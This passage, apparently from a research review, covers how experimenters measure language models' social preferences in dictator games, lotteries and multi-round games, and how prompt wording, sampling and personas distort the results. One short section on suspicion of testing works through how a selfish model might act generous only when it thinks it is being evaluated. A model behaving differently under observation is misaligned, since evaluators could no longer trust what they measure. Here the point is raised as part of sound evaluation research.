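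These ratings concern the norm, but users may still want a model to get them as much money as possible. If the prompt doesn't state the user's wishes, a model that picks (6, 6) over (10, 0) may care about the third party, or it may be doing what it expects the user to find appropriate. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter can state in one version of the prompt that the user wants as much money as possible, and in another that the user wants a fair division. A model that picks (6, 6) only in the second version is following the user's wishes.

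## How far the answers depend on wording, order and sampling

A model that serves its user should choose differently when it learns that the user wants a fair division. Its choices shouldn't change when a prompt says "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin" or lists the options in reverse, but some changes of this kind affect models' choices considerably. Three assumptions that experimenters make about human participants are also doubtful for a language model: that the same person answers every question, that they understand the task, and that they have never seen it before.

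### A hundred answers from one model

Suppose a researcher gives one model the same dictator game in 100 new conversations, and the model offers half in 90 of them. These answers only estimate how likely this model is to offer half in reply to this prompt. They are not comparable to 90 of 100 people sharing equally, because they all come from one model. Another 900 conversations would make the estimate more precise but would not provide evidence about other models or prompts.

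*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychological research with language models, warns that researchers who count such answers as participants inflate their sample size and get confidence intervals that are too narrow. The error can be large. Suppose a model's average offer varies between equivalent wordings with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and its answers to any one wording vary with a standard deviation of 5. A researcher collects ten answers to each of ten wordings and wants to know the average offer over all such wordings:

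- Treating the 100 answers as independent gives a standard error of √(10² + 5²)/√100 = 1.1 points.
- The correct standard error is √(10²/10 + 5²/100) = 3.2 points.

With the same number of questions but 100 wordings and one answer to each, the correct figure would be 1.1 points. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore recommends grouping answers by model, condition or question in the analysis. A researcher who has tested only a few models should describe the differences between them without generalizing to others. Generalizing to other questions is safer if the researcher sampled the original questions from a defined population.

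The spread of a model's answers depends partly on the sampling temperature, whereas the spread of people's answers shows how much people differ. By changing the temperature, a researcher can make the same model look like a nearly unanimous population or a divided one. Suppose a model at temperature 1 answers "half" 90% of the time and "nothing" otherwise, each as a single token. The odds of "half" are 9 to 1. Halving the temperature squares them to 81 to 1, so the model answers "half" about 99% of the time. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 reduces the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%.

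Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, measured this spread in five decisions from well-known games, as a fraction of the range of possible answers. It averaged 0.231 for people, 0.218 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.110 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3. They used each model's default temperature, which was 1 for GPT-4o but 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3, so the models differ partly because of their settings. Llama's spread is close to the human one, but that doesn't mean its preferences differ between conversations the way preferences differ between people.

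Sometimes a model's answers hardly vary. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) cites earlier findings of a "correct-answer effect", in which a large share of the answers fall into the same category, as if the question had a right answer.

### What a new conversation removes

When each question is asked in a separate conversation, a model can't detect what the experimenter is varying or adjust its answer to fit earlier ones. But it also lacks a source of consistency that people have, which is memory of their earlier choices.

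Suppose a model plays a selfish person in half of its conversations and someone who maximizes the total in the other half. The selfish character ranks (10, 0) above (6, 6) and (6, 6) above (5, 12). The other character has the opposite ranking, because the totals are 10, 12 and 17. Both characters have transitive preferences. But if the experimenter asks about the three pairs in three separate conversations, each answer is equally likely to go either way, so the answers form a cycle a quarter of the time, as often as random answers would. Asking about all three pairs in one conversation would never produce a cycle if the model kept to one character throughout.

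When a model answers all the questions in one conversation, it can see its earlier answers and repeat whatever rule it used. Asking each question in a separate conversation is a stronger test of whether the model applies the same preference to every question, which we need to know before we assign it a single w.

### The budget tasks in three formats

Wang and colleagues also repeated the budget tasks that Chen and colleagues had given to GPT-3.5. In their baseline, the model divided 100 points 25 times within one conversation and could name any division. The prompt contained an example and questions to check that the model understood the task. Wang and colleagues reviewed twelve published experiments on models and found that nearly all had neither an example nor such questions.

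They then changed one feature at a time. In one variant, all 25 tasks appeared in a single prompt. In another, the model had to pick from 21 listed divisions. They ran each version 100 times per model. The table gives the mean CCEI when the model divided points between itself and another agent:

| Model | Baseline | All tasks in one prompt | Listed options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
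| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

The two large models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, were consistent in every format. The two small ones became much less consistent when they had to answer everything at once, and Qwen's score in a similar task with two risky assets fell even further, from 0.980 to 0.739. The listed options were five points apart, and rounding to the nearest option can alone cause small violations. But rounding can't explain most of the drop in the small models, because the large models had the same options and lost almost nothing.

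Wang and colleagues recommend the baseline format because it resembles the way people take such tests. That format also lets a model copy its earlier answers, and none of the three formats puts each question in a separate conversation. The high scores therefore show that a model can keep to a rule, but not that it would choose the same rule if tested again.

Their other results suggest that it might not. Giving the model a gender, age, education, ethnicity or occupation had no significant effect on the CCEI in any of 112 comparisons. But in the games, including the dictator and ultimatum games, such personas significantly changed decisions in 36% of comparisons, and listing the options changed them in 55%. A model's choices can satisfy GARP perfectly under each of two prompts but be selfish under one and generous under the other, so a high CCEI doesn't mean that its preferences are stable.

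These percentages include every statistically significant difference, however small. With 100 runs per version, even DeepSeek's change from 0.999 to 1.000 was significant, although it has no practical importance. GPT-4o offered exactly half in all of its baseline dictator games, and such uniform answers make even a slight change easy to detect.

### Rewording the dictator game

*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) used ten neutral versions of the dictator game, such as a request to decide how to distribute $10 "between you and a participant". The study ran each version ten times at temperature 1 on each of eight models: DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B.

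They also varied three other things, with eight variants of each:

- the system prompt, which sets a model's general instructions before the conversation starts;
- the amount, including numbers with 10 or 20 decimal places;
- the unit, including several currencies, litres of water and kilograms of rice.

Most models usually split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28% on average, according to a meta-analysis that Einwiller and colleagues cite. When models didn't split it equally, they mostly gave away more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of it. Qwen was selfish more often than the others.

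DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an equal split when the wording, amount or unit changed, while Gemini, Grok and to some extent Mixtral were erratic. Gemini was far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". The two words mean the same thing, so this comparison isolates the effect of wording. A change from dollars to rice is harder to interpret, because even a person with stable preferences may share food and money differently. Gemini also gave away a larger share of larger amounts, whereas people tend to give a smaller share.

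Short system prompts such as "You are an assistant" made little difference, but longer ones taken from real products sometimes changed the models' choices. DeepSeek's own system prompt made Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek more generous, and Grok's made Gemini and GPT more generous, while Claude's prompt had little effect. Einwiller and colleagues inconsistently list Llama both among the models that became more generous and among those that hardly changed. A preference measured without a system prompt may therefore differ from the one a product's users encounter.

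The steady answers of DeepSeek and Claude across wordings, amounts and units could reflect either a stable preference for equal payoffs or a fixed habit of answering "half". The variations can't distinguish the two because none of them changed how much the recipient got for each dollar given. If each dollar given became two dollars for the recipient, a model that prefers equal payoffs would give a third of its money instead of half.

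Each model also classified its own answers, and the analysis excluded refusals and unusable classifications. If a model misclassified its answers, the errors would look like unstable preferences.

Ma's 2024 study of dictator games, *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, also found that models' generosity depended on both the model and the prompt, with no clear pattern. If so, researchers can't correct for wording with a general rule and have to test its effect on each model.

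### Odds as numbers and odds as histories

Experimenters who use lotteries must also choose how to present the odds. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared two ways of doing this with 20 language models and 360 people in the United States, using choices that involved no third party. In one version, the prompt stated the odds, for example a 70% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. In the other, it listed 20 or 100 past outcomes of the same lottery.

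Ge and colleagues used three basic pairs of lotteries and varied their order, whether the outcomes were gains or losses, and whether they asked the model for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a mathematical one. Each model answered each version ten times. The researchers then correlated the models' choice frequencies with the choices of an agent that always maximizes expected payoff.

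The correlations with the benchmark were between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models tested (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and below 0.5 for the conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the benchmark, but Ge and colleagues had picked lotteries where people tend to depart from it. Neither group of models closely resembled people. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku had the highest correlation with the human participants, at 0.42.

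The order of the options and their wording as gains or losses strongly influenced the conversational models but hardly affected the reasoning models. People were more like the reasoning models in both respects. Among the open-weight models, versions trained for mathematical reasoning consistently behaved like the reasoning models, while their conversational counterparts behaved like the other conversational models. This suggests that the mathematical training made the difference.

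When the odds were presented as a history of outcomes, every leading model moved away from maximizing expected payoff. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the conversational models. Most open-weight reasoning models also changed a lot. People moved closer to maximizing expected payoff.

Part of this gap may not be a mistake, because a history shows the odds only approximately. An outcome with a 5% chance is missing from 36% of histories with 20 draws, and an agent that has never seen it may reasonably ignore it. With 100 draws, it is missing from fewer than 1%. Many models came closer to maximizing expected payoff when the history was longer.

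Asking for an explanation also changed the models' choices. A one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to the benchmark, but a mathematical one often undid some of the improvement, especially in conversational models. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were stable in all three versions. Ge and colleagues didn't separate explanations given before the choice from those given after it, though only the former can influence the choice.

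Order and wording did not affect the reasoning models' choices in a task that they could solve by calculating an average. In lotteries over allocations, their choices also depend on how much weight they give the third party's points, and that weight may still vary with the wording.

A list of past draws can also affect how an agent treats a third party. If the list shows that the third party won nothing in 15 of 20 earlier draws, an agent that cares about fair chances may want to make up for this bad luck, although it would ignore a stated 75% chance of nothing in a lottery nobody has played yet. The experimenter should therefore describe the past draws as other people's.

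### Games that the model has read about

Most people who take part in laboratory experiments have never heard of the dictator game, but a language model's training data probably includes many descriptions of it, along with results and opinions about what a fair person does. The model might repeat published results, or it might have learned which answer such texts present as right.

In a January 2023 version of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023) tested for the first problem. He gave OpenAI's GPT-3 models dictator games that the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin had published in 2002, in which the dictator picks one of two allocations. He then asked text-davinci-003, the most capable of the models, what fraction of people had chosen a particular option in four of the games. Its answers were off by 21 to 57 percentage points. For one game it answered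 43%, when everyone had chosen that option.

The model evidently couldn't recite the results, but it could still have learned that fairness earns approval.

Without further instructions, text-davinci-003 chose the allocations with the larger total payoff. Horton then added one sentence to the prompt to tell the model that it cared only about fairness, only about the total payoff or only about its own payoff. text-davinci-003's choices changed accordingly, while the weaker models typically picked the same option whatever the instruction.

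In the February revision of the same paper, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) repeated the games with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek. Each model played each game 100 times at temperature 1. Without a persona, Llama tended to choose selfishly and the other three favoured the larger total. All four differed from the human participants, although their training data almost certainly included the original paper.

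When the prompt assigned a persona, the models almost always followed the instruction. An exception was the choice between (200, 800) and (0, 0). An agent that cares only about equal payoffs would choose (0, 0), but DeepSeek and Llama did not, even when told to care only about fairness. They may have interpreted fairness as something other than equality regardless of how little each person receives.

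Cook and colleagues' fictional biographies had little influence on most models' offers. Horton's personas may have had more effect because they state a preference directly, while an age and an occupation don't specify one. But the choices a model makes while playing an assigned character don't measure its own w.

Horton and colleagues use this flexibility to predict people's choices. For GPT-4o, the mixture that best matched the original participants was 53% selfish agents, 37% agents that maximized the total payoff and 10% agents that cared about equality. These weights describe the people being imitated. In new two-stage games, such mixtures had a mean squared error of 0.094, averaged over the models, compared with 0.182 for models without personas.

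Researchers can test whether a result depends on a familiar text by changing the story. Horton and colleagues did this with a survey question about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels after a storm, which GPT-4 answered in the role of people with different political views. The pattern of answers stayed largely the same with new stories, including some that GPT-4 wrote to provoke different answers. But translating the question into ten languages reduced the difference between the socialists' and moderates' answers from 1.44 to 0.60 points on a four-point scale.

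### Confusion and suspicion

Tilli, in her proposal for the Cooperative AI Foundation, adds that agents built on current language models are not very strategic or goal-directed. A model may cooperate in a game because it has failed to work out how it could gain by defecting. Mistaking this for goodwill gives false reassurance, because a more capable model might work it out and defect.

Choosing between allocations requires no strategy, but a confused model can still look generous. A model that picks a division at random gives away half on average, far more than people do. The same problem arises with lotteries. Suppose an experimenter offers a choice between (0, 100) for certain and (100, 0) with a probability that rises from 5% to 95%, and uses the share of sure choices as the probability equivalent. A model that chooses at random takes the sure allocation half of the time, so the experimenter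 records u(0, 100) = 0.5 and concludes that the model is quite altruistic.

A model may also understand the task and suspect it is a test. Tilli cites several studies from 2024 and 2025 as evidence that models change their behaviour when they recognize an evaluation. She considers the risk greatest in scenarios that look very different from a model's normal work, and a request to divide $10 with a stranger is one of those.

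If an agent suspects that it is being tested, even a slight wish to look good could hide a selfish preference. Suppose a selfish agent chooses between (10, 0) and (6, 6) and believes that the payoffs are real with probability q. If they are not real, it is being tested, and looking fair is worth one point to it. Choosing (6, 6) lowers its expected payoff by 4q points and gains it an average of 1 − q points from looking fair, so it chooses (6, 6) whenever q is below 20%. An experimenter who measures this agent only in obvious tests will conclude that it is generous.

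There is no direct evidence that suspecting a test changes how a model chooses between allocations. None of the experiments described so far compares a model's choices with and without that suspicion. Masked versions of the dictator game come closest, but they also change what the model is asked to do. Telling the model that it is being tested isn't a clean comparison either, because the model also learns that nobody will receive the payoffs.

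Researchers could write many natural variations of the same choice and ask the model, in separate conversations, how likely each prompt is to come from an experiment. If the model is consistently more generous on the prompts it rates as more likely to be experimental, recognizing an experiment may be affecting its choices. The variations also differ in other ways, so this correlation would justify further tests but would not prove the effect.

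### Checks and their costs

Several inexpensive checks can separate a stable preference from an artefact of the prompt:

| Check | What it can detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the options and swap their labels | A habit of picking one position or letter | Half as many answers per order, or twice as many questions |
| Use many wordings | Dependence on a particular phrase | No extra questions if new wordings replace repetitions, but somebody must check that they mean the same |
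| Offer (10, 10) against (6, 6) | Guessing | A few questions |
| Ask who receives what under each option | Misunderstood rules | A few questions, in separate conversations so that they don't influence the choice |
| Change the price of giving | A fixed rule, such as always offering half | A new set of tasks |
| Invent new amounts and stories | Answers learned from published experiments | No existing human results for comparison |
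| Ask the same questions within one conversation and across several | A preference that changes between conversations | Twice as many questions |
| Present the odds both as numbers and as histories | Dependence on the form of the lottery | Longer prompts and some sampling error |

A model's choices should stay the same when only the wording or order changes, but they should respond to changes in payoffs or prices. Both checks are needed because a model that always offers half passes the first and fails the second.

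Testing every combination of 19 probabilities, ten wordings, two orders, two ways of presenting the odds and three requests for explanation would take 2,280 prompts, or 22,800 answers with ten per prompt. Drawing a random combination for each question shows the average effect of each feature with far fewer answers. However, this method may miss features that matter only in combination, and Ge and colleagues warn that such interactions can make averages misleading.

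The fees for running models are often a minor obstacle. All the experiments in the 2023 version of Horton's paper cost about $50, although models that reason at length cost more per answer. Recruiting new human participants costs more, and the time needed to write equivalent prompts is also a bigger obstacle than the fees. Einwiller and colleagues wrote theirs by hand because they doubted that prompts generated by a model would be neutral.

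Because these experiments cost little, researchers can also easily try prompts until one gives the result they want. If a model has no tendency towards spite, and each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Horton and colleagues recommend reporting results for many versions of a prompt and publishing the code. Researchers should also choose the wordings before they see any answers.

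Finally, researchers should estimate w separately for each wording. If ten wordings give values between 0.2 and 0.3, the model will probably give up about a quarter of a point so that the third party gains one, at least in tasks of this kind. If the values range from −0.3 to 0.6 and sampling error can't account for the spread, even the sign of w depends on the wording, and they should report the range instead of the average.

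## Whether measured preferences predict behaviour elsewhere

Suppose a model's weight on the third party is 0.25 in ten wordings of the same task. We still don't know how the model will behave when it negotiates a price or shares a resource. A fitted utility function can succeed at three increasingly difficult things:

- fitting the choices from which the researcher estimated it;
- predicting new choices of the same kind;
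- predicting behaviour in a different setting.

A function that predicts a model's choices from menus may not predict its behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a model picks the larger total in every two-option menu. The function x + y fits all its choices and perfectly predicts its answers to new menus. But the model may apply this rule only to questions that look like textbook exercises, and keep everything it can when it bargains for a user.

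Researchers have some evidence of the third kind for people. In the human experiment behind Saponara and colleagues' work, for example, people with a higher orientation angle on the Slider Measure also cooperated more in a game. The evidence for language models is recent and much less favourable.

### One utility function for tests and games

Abels and colleagues estimated the same utility function twice for each model, once from preference tests and once from games. With simpler letters than theirs, the function is:

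U = [m((1 − s)X + sY) − g|X − Y| + kE] / 10

X is the model's own earnings and Y is its partner's. E is an environmental benefit or harm, which the prompt gives as a number and never adds to anyone's earnings. The weight on money is m, and s is the share of this weight that goes to the partner's money. A gap between the two payoffs counts against an option if g is positive and in its favour if g is negative. The weight on the environment is k. Only the ratios between the weights affect choices, so m, |g| and k are scaled to add up to 1.

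If g is zero and the environment isn't at stake, the function reduces to the weighted sum x + wy with w = s/(1 − s). A share of 0.5 gives w = 1, and a share of 0 gives w = 0.

The function cannot represent a spiteful agent, one that wants its partner to have less whether the agent is ahead or behind. The coefficient on the partner's earnings is ms + g when the model is ahead and ms − g when it is behind. These add up to 2ms, which is at least zero because s cannot be negative, so they can't both be negative. A mildly spiteful model would probably look selfish.

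### Separating preferences from short planning

Games with several rounds add another difficulty, because a choice also depends on how far ahead the model looks. One example is a two-round public goods game in which each token the model contributes returns 0.6 tokens to the model and gives 0.8 to its partner, who copies the model's contribution from the previous round.

A selfish model that plans ahead contributes in the first round because it loses 0.4 per token now but gains 0.8 in the next round, when the partner copies it. A selfish model that considers only the current round contributes nothing. An analyst who assumes that all models consider only the current round will conclude that the first model is an altruist with w above 0.5. An analyst who assumes that all models plan ahead will conclude that the second model is extremely spiteful, with w below −1, because each token contributed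 in the first round eventually leaves both players 0.4 better off.

Abels and colleagues therefore estimate several behavioural parameters together with the preferences. Two of them, the sensitivity to differences in utility and the lapse rate ε, also appear in the choice curve for lotteries. The new ones are a discount factor for later rounds, the probability ω that the model looks only one round ahead, and a tendency to repeat the previous action. With eleven possible actions, the probability of an action is:

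P = (1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · P(full planning) + ω · P(one round)] + ε/11

Each probability inside the square brackets comes from the logit formula, with a bonus or penalty for repeating the last action. Different combinations of parameters can explain the same choices. For example, a low contribution may come from a low weight on the partner, from discounting or from a short planning horizon. Because the estimation is Bayesian, this ambiguity appears as wider uncertainty about the preferences.

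### Generous in tests, selfish in games

The experiment used three open-weight models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The fifteen tests contained 220 menus, including dictator choices, the Slider Measure, budgets, and choices between money for the model and money for an environmental cause.

The models also played three games with a scripted partner for one to five rounds: the public goods game, the Collective-Risk Dilemma and a common-pool resource game. In the Collective-Risk Dilemma, low contributions can lead to a collective loss. In the common-pool resource game, both players draw on a shared stock. As they extract more in total, each unit of effort earns less, and the stock can collapse.

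Without a persona, all three models looked generous in the tests, dividing the weight on money about equally between themselves and the other party, which corresponds to w = 1. In every game, however, the partner's estimated share of the weight on money was close to zero. The weight on the environment was also high in the tests and much lower in the games, while the weight on inequality was close to zero in both.

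The difference is large enough to reverse a decision. With the returns in the example above, an agent with w = 1 contributes all ten tokens in a one-round public goods game, and an agent with w = 0 contributes none.

The parameters could differ and still predict the same choices, so Abels and colleagues also used the functions fitted to the tests to predict choices in the last round of each game. No rounds follow, so planning cannot affect those choices. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than the functions predicted. The gap was widest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept most of their tokens and left their partners with little.

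Partners did better in the other two games, but this doesn't show that the models cared about them. In the common-pool game, suppose a player who puts in x units of effort earns 10 + 0.2x(12 − total effort) tokens, and the partner puts in 4 units. A selfish model maximizes its earnings at x = 4, which gives both players 13.2 tokens. At x = 10, it would earn only 6. A selfish model therefore limits its effort to increase its own earnings, and this also benefits the partner.

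Something other than planning must explain the gap between tests and games, and there are several possible explanations. The games put more objectives in conflict at once. They also involve a partner who acts, and a model may not reward one who contributes nothing, but the utility function has no term for such reciprocity. Some tests refer to recognizable environmental causes or emission permits, while the games use abstract units. Each game also had only one description, so wording could account for part of the gap. Whatever the explanation, a user of the test scores would have made the wrong prediction about the games.

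### From one game to another

For the comparison between games, Abels and colleagues wrote 24 personas for the models, such as one that cares only about the environment and one that cares equally about its own money, equality and the environment. The researchers had target weights for all but one persona, which cares about nothing at stake in the games.

The models broadly followed these instructions. The correlation between target and estimated weights was 0.92 in the Collective-Risk Dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the tests. These correlations measure how well the models followed an assigned persona, not whether preferences transfer between settings. They are also higher because many of the targets were extreme, and extreme targets are easy to tell apart. When the target for the partner's share was 0 or 1, the average estimates in the games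 were 0.05 and 0.93. But personas with a target weight on money of one third or one half had nearly the same average estimated weight, 0.47 and 0.48.

How closely the agents followed their personas also varied with the setting. A persona that cares only about the environment should have a k of 1. The average estimate was 0.95 in the tests, 0.99 in the Collective-Risk Dilemma and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. The test result would not have predicted that low estimate.

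Some of these departures from the targets are systematic. Within each game, the fitted parameters predicted new scenarios better than the target weights did, even when the researchers re-estimated the behavioural parameters around the targets.

The weights estimated in one game generally correlated with those in another about as strongly as the targets did, and sometimes more strongly. The weights from the tests usually correlated less strongly, particularly for money and the environment.

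Abels and colleagues then used all the parameters fitted in one game to predict behaviour in another, without refitting them. They compared these predictions with those of a benchmark agent that has the target weights and almost always takes the best action. In most cases, the transferred parameters predicted the models' most likely action better than the benchmark did. They did modestly worse when Qwen's parameters were transferred to the common-pool game and when Muse's were transferred from the common-pool game to the public goods game. Parameters from the Collective-Risk Dilemma predicted behaviour in each of the other two games better than parameters from the third game did, for all three models and on all six measures of accuracy.

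This is predictive success, but it doesn't show that a model has a stable preference of its own. The persona was part of the prompt in both games, so the transferred parameters may capture how a model interprets a particular instruction. The benchmark is also easy to beat on some measures, because it gives almost no probability to any action except the best one and is penalised heavily whenever a model does something else.

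The evidence is weaker for models without personas. Their estimated share for the partner was consistently close to zero across the three games, but this is a weak test of whether differences in generosity carry over from one game to another. A better test would use many models that differ in their default generosity and check whether the most generous in one game are also the most generous in the next.

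### Working for a preferred outcome

We might expect a model to work harder for an outcome it prefers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this with the seven models whose Thurstonian utilities had predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The outcomes were policies or lives saved, for people of a given religion or nationality or for animals of a given species.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, or translated from Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in this outcome. One prompt used an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking, and the other used one from the bottom third. Three language models judged the two texts in both orders without seeing the outcomes, and the majority decided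 which was better.

The same procedure tested three other changes to the prompt:

| First text | Second text | Judges preferred the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal for the greatest effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

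The preferred outcome made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the appeal for effort improved the text in 25 of them, so the test could detect large changes in quality. The upper end of the interval for preferred outcomes is a win rate of 53.6%. If we treat quality as normally distributed with the same spread in each comparison, that win rate corresponds to about an eighth of the improvement from the appeal. The average effect is unlikely to be larger than that, although the effect for a single model or task could be.

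The appeal succeeded partly because the judges tended to favour longer texts. It made incident reports about 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two words.

The researchers also checked whether the outcomes were too similar in utility. A larger gap between the two utilities didn't raise the win rate, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives didn't produce better texts than a competition with no stated outcome. Letting the models reason before writing an essay made no difference either.

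### Advice, refusals and test scores

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues found a more mixed result across several kinds of behaviour. At the UK AI Security Institute, they tested five unnamed frontier models on preferences among 72 entities to which a user could donate. Each model compared all 2,556 pairs five times and also ranked 36 of the entities directly. In every model, the direct ranking and the ranking from pairwise comparisons correlated at 0.91 or higher.

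In separate conversations, the models advised a user which of two entities to support. The ranking from this advice correlated with the ranking from the preference questions at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models recommended how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91.

This is a modest kind of transfer, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have led the models to use their own rankings. Still, the result matters in practice because a user who asks for advice may receive the model's preferences without knowing it.

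All five models also refused to give this advice more often when they ranked the entities low. Slama and colleagues point out that their correlations do not establish causality. The same safety training could lead a model both to rank a controversial organization low and to refuse more often.

One test of performance used yes/no questions about short passages from a benchmark called BoolQ. Models were told that the user was in a competition and would donate the winnings to a named entity if the answers were correct. Two of the five models were more accurate when they preferred the entity. A third was less accurate when it preferred the entity, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two sets of questions. The remaining two models showed no clear relationship between preference and accuracy.

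Even the positive effects were very small. One model's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427.

The models also did longer tasks with tools, including finding information and solving security puzzles. Preferences had no significant effect, but these tests could have missed one. They compared only the five most preferred entities with the five least preferred, with 400 runs per group on the security puzzles and 1,325 on the other tasks. Even if all runs were independent, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 3.5 percentage points on the security puzzles and 1.9 on the other tasks. An effect of half a percentage point, like the one on the reading questions, would be too small to detect.

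### Three readings of the missing effort

One reading is that the rankings are not motives. A model can learn that saving more lives is better, and rank outcomes consistently on that basis, without anything in it that works towards saving lives. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* favours this reading, which fits the finding that larger differences in utility didn't produce better work.

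The models may instead have doubted that anybody would fund the outcome. Even a real reward is hard for a model to verify, and these were imaginary. The models wrote worse texts when the outcome was harmful, so they did not simply ignore this part of the prompt. However, this does not show that they believed the project would receive money, because a model trained to avoid helping with harmful projects may write a worse text whenever such a project is mentioned.

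Finally, output quality may be a poor test of whether preferences affect behaviour. Developers train models to do good work for anyone who asks, which may leave little room for preferences to affect it. Slama and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for their small effects. If they are right, preferences could matter more in ambiguous situations or in models with weaker training for helpfulness.

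To evaluate these readings, suppose an agent chooses the quality q of its work to maximize p(q)·Δu − c(q), where p(q) is its chance of winning, Δu is the utility it gains if the outcome is funded, and c(q) is the utility it loses through effort. If c(q) is always zero, the agent does its best for any outcome it likes at all, so a highly preferred outcome can't improve the work further. This would explain the null result, but not why appeals for effort improved the work. If effort does reduce utility, the null result requires that Δu is close to zero, that the agent believes quality hardly affects its chance of winning, or that some habit fixes the quality regardless of the outcome. The experiment can't distinguish between these three explanations.

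The first reading is the simplest for writing tasks, but it doesn't imply that a spiteful ranking is harmless. A spiteful agent can cause harm by choosing to fight rather than settle, even if its essays are no worse. That choice is more like giving advice or dividing money than like writing well.

The third reading does not vindicate the preference tests either. They predicted contributions to a public good badly, even though those contributions are choices between payoffs, like the choices in the tests.

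A more relevant experiment would first use lotteries over allocations to estimate each model's w and attitude to risk. Each model would then choose whether to settle or fight in a negotiation like the one in the first section, where a risk-neutral agent fights only if w is below −1/3. The experimenter could predict each model's choice before the negotiation begins, then test whether these predictions are more accurate than those made by assuming every model is selfish.

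### Installing a social preference

Researchers can also give a model a known preference and check whether its behaviour matches. Saponara and colleagues prompted eight models to act according to the orientation angles of people who had played a centipede game, and compared the models' choices with those people's.

In this game, two players take turns deciding whether to take or pass. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. A player who takes gets 75% of the pot, the other player gets 25%, and the game ends. If nobody takes by the sixth turn, each player gets nothing in one version and half the pot in the other.

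When a player should take depends on its social preference w, the weight it puts on the other player's payoff. If the first player takes on the first turn, it gets 30 and the other player gets 10. If it passes and the other player takes on the second turn, the first player gets 20 and the other gets 60. A first player who expects this passes only if 20 + 60w exceeds 30 + 10w, which requires w above 0.2. By the same calculation, passing on the fifth turn requires w above 0.69. On the last turn of the version that ends with nothing, the choice is between (180, 60) and (0, 0), so any player with w above −3 takes.

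The conditioned models followed this pattern. Models given a higher angle in the prompt were less likely to take at each turn, except on the last turn of the version where both players get nothing if nobody takes. On that turn, the probability of taking was above 80% at every angle and rose slightly with the angle, as expected if generous agents want to save both players from losing everything.

Conditioning also brought the models closer to people. The average difference between the models' and people's probabilities of taking fell from 0.46 to 0.28 in the version that ends with an equal split, and from 0.32 to 0.24 in the version that ends with nothing. These errors are still large. In the version that ends with nothing, an agent that tosses a coin on every turn was closer to people than six of the eight conditioned models were.

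A good match doesn't require the model to understand the game. GPT-5.4 Mini had the closest fit in the version with an equal split, although it passed the comprehension test from the human experiment less than 23% of the time.

Saponara and colleagues conclude that the method can be useful for simulating people even if models don't have stable social preferences. The models only need to reproduce the choices a generous or selfish person would make. So the experiment doesn't show that a prompt gives a model a social preference, because the orientation is an instruction that applies only while the prompt is present.

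Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so its effect can persist without an instruction. An experimenter could use Buchanan and Foster's method for setting a model's risk aversion to train a model on choices generated by an explicit social utility function, such as x − 0.25y. The experimenter would then know the correct w, whereas a persona's target weights depend on how somebody translated words into numbers.

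Such a model would be useful for checking the measuring methods. If price lists recover a w of −0.25 but the model shares generously in a public goods game, the training has taught it how to answer price lists rather than a general preference. If the model behaves spitefully in the game but the price lists give a w of zero, the lists have failed to detect its preference. It would be best to train on one format and test on several others, including lotteries, since a model tested on the format it was trained on may only have memorized a rule.

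### Pairs of agents that share a risk

When agents interact, very different behaviour can produce a similar result. Okada and colleagues compared 400 pairs of agents with people in their shared-risk task, where each player chooses a location and the pair lands halfway between their choices. Each agent first played alone, which showed how bold or cautious it was.

People and agents both compromised when they had a partner. Cautious players moved towards riskier locations, and bold players moved towards safer ones. Bold players moved further among people, but cautious players moved further among agents.

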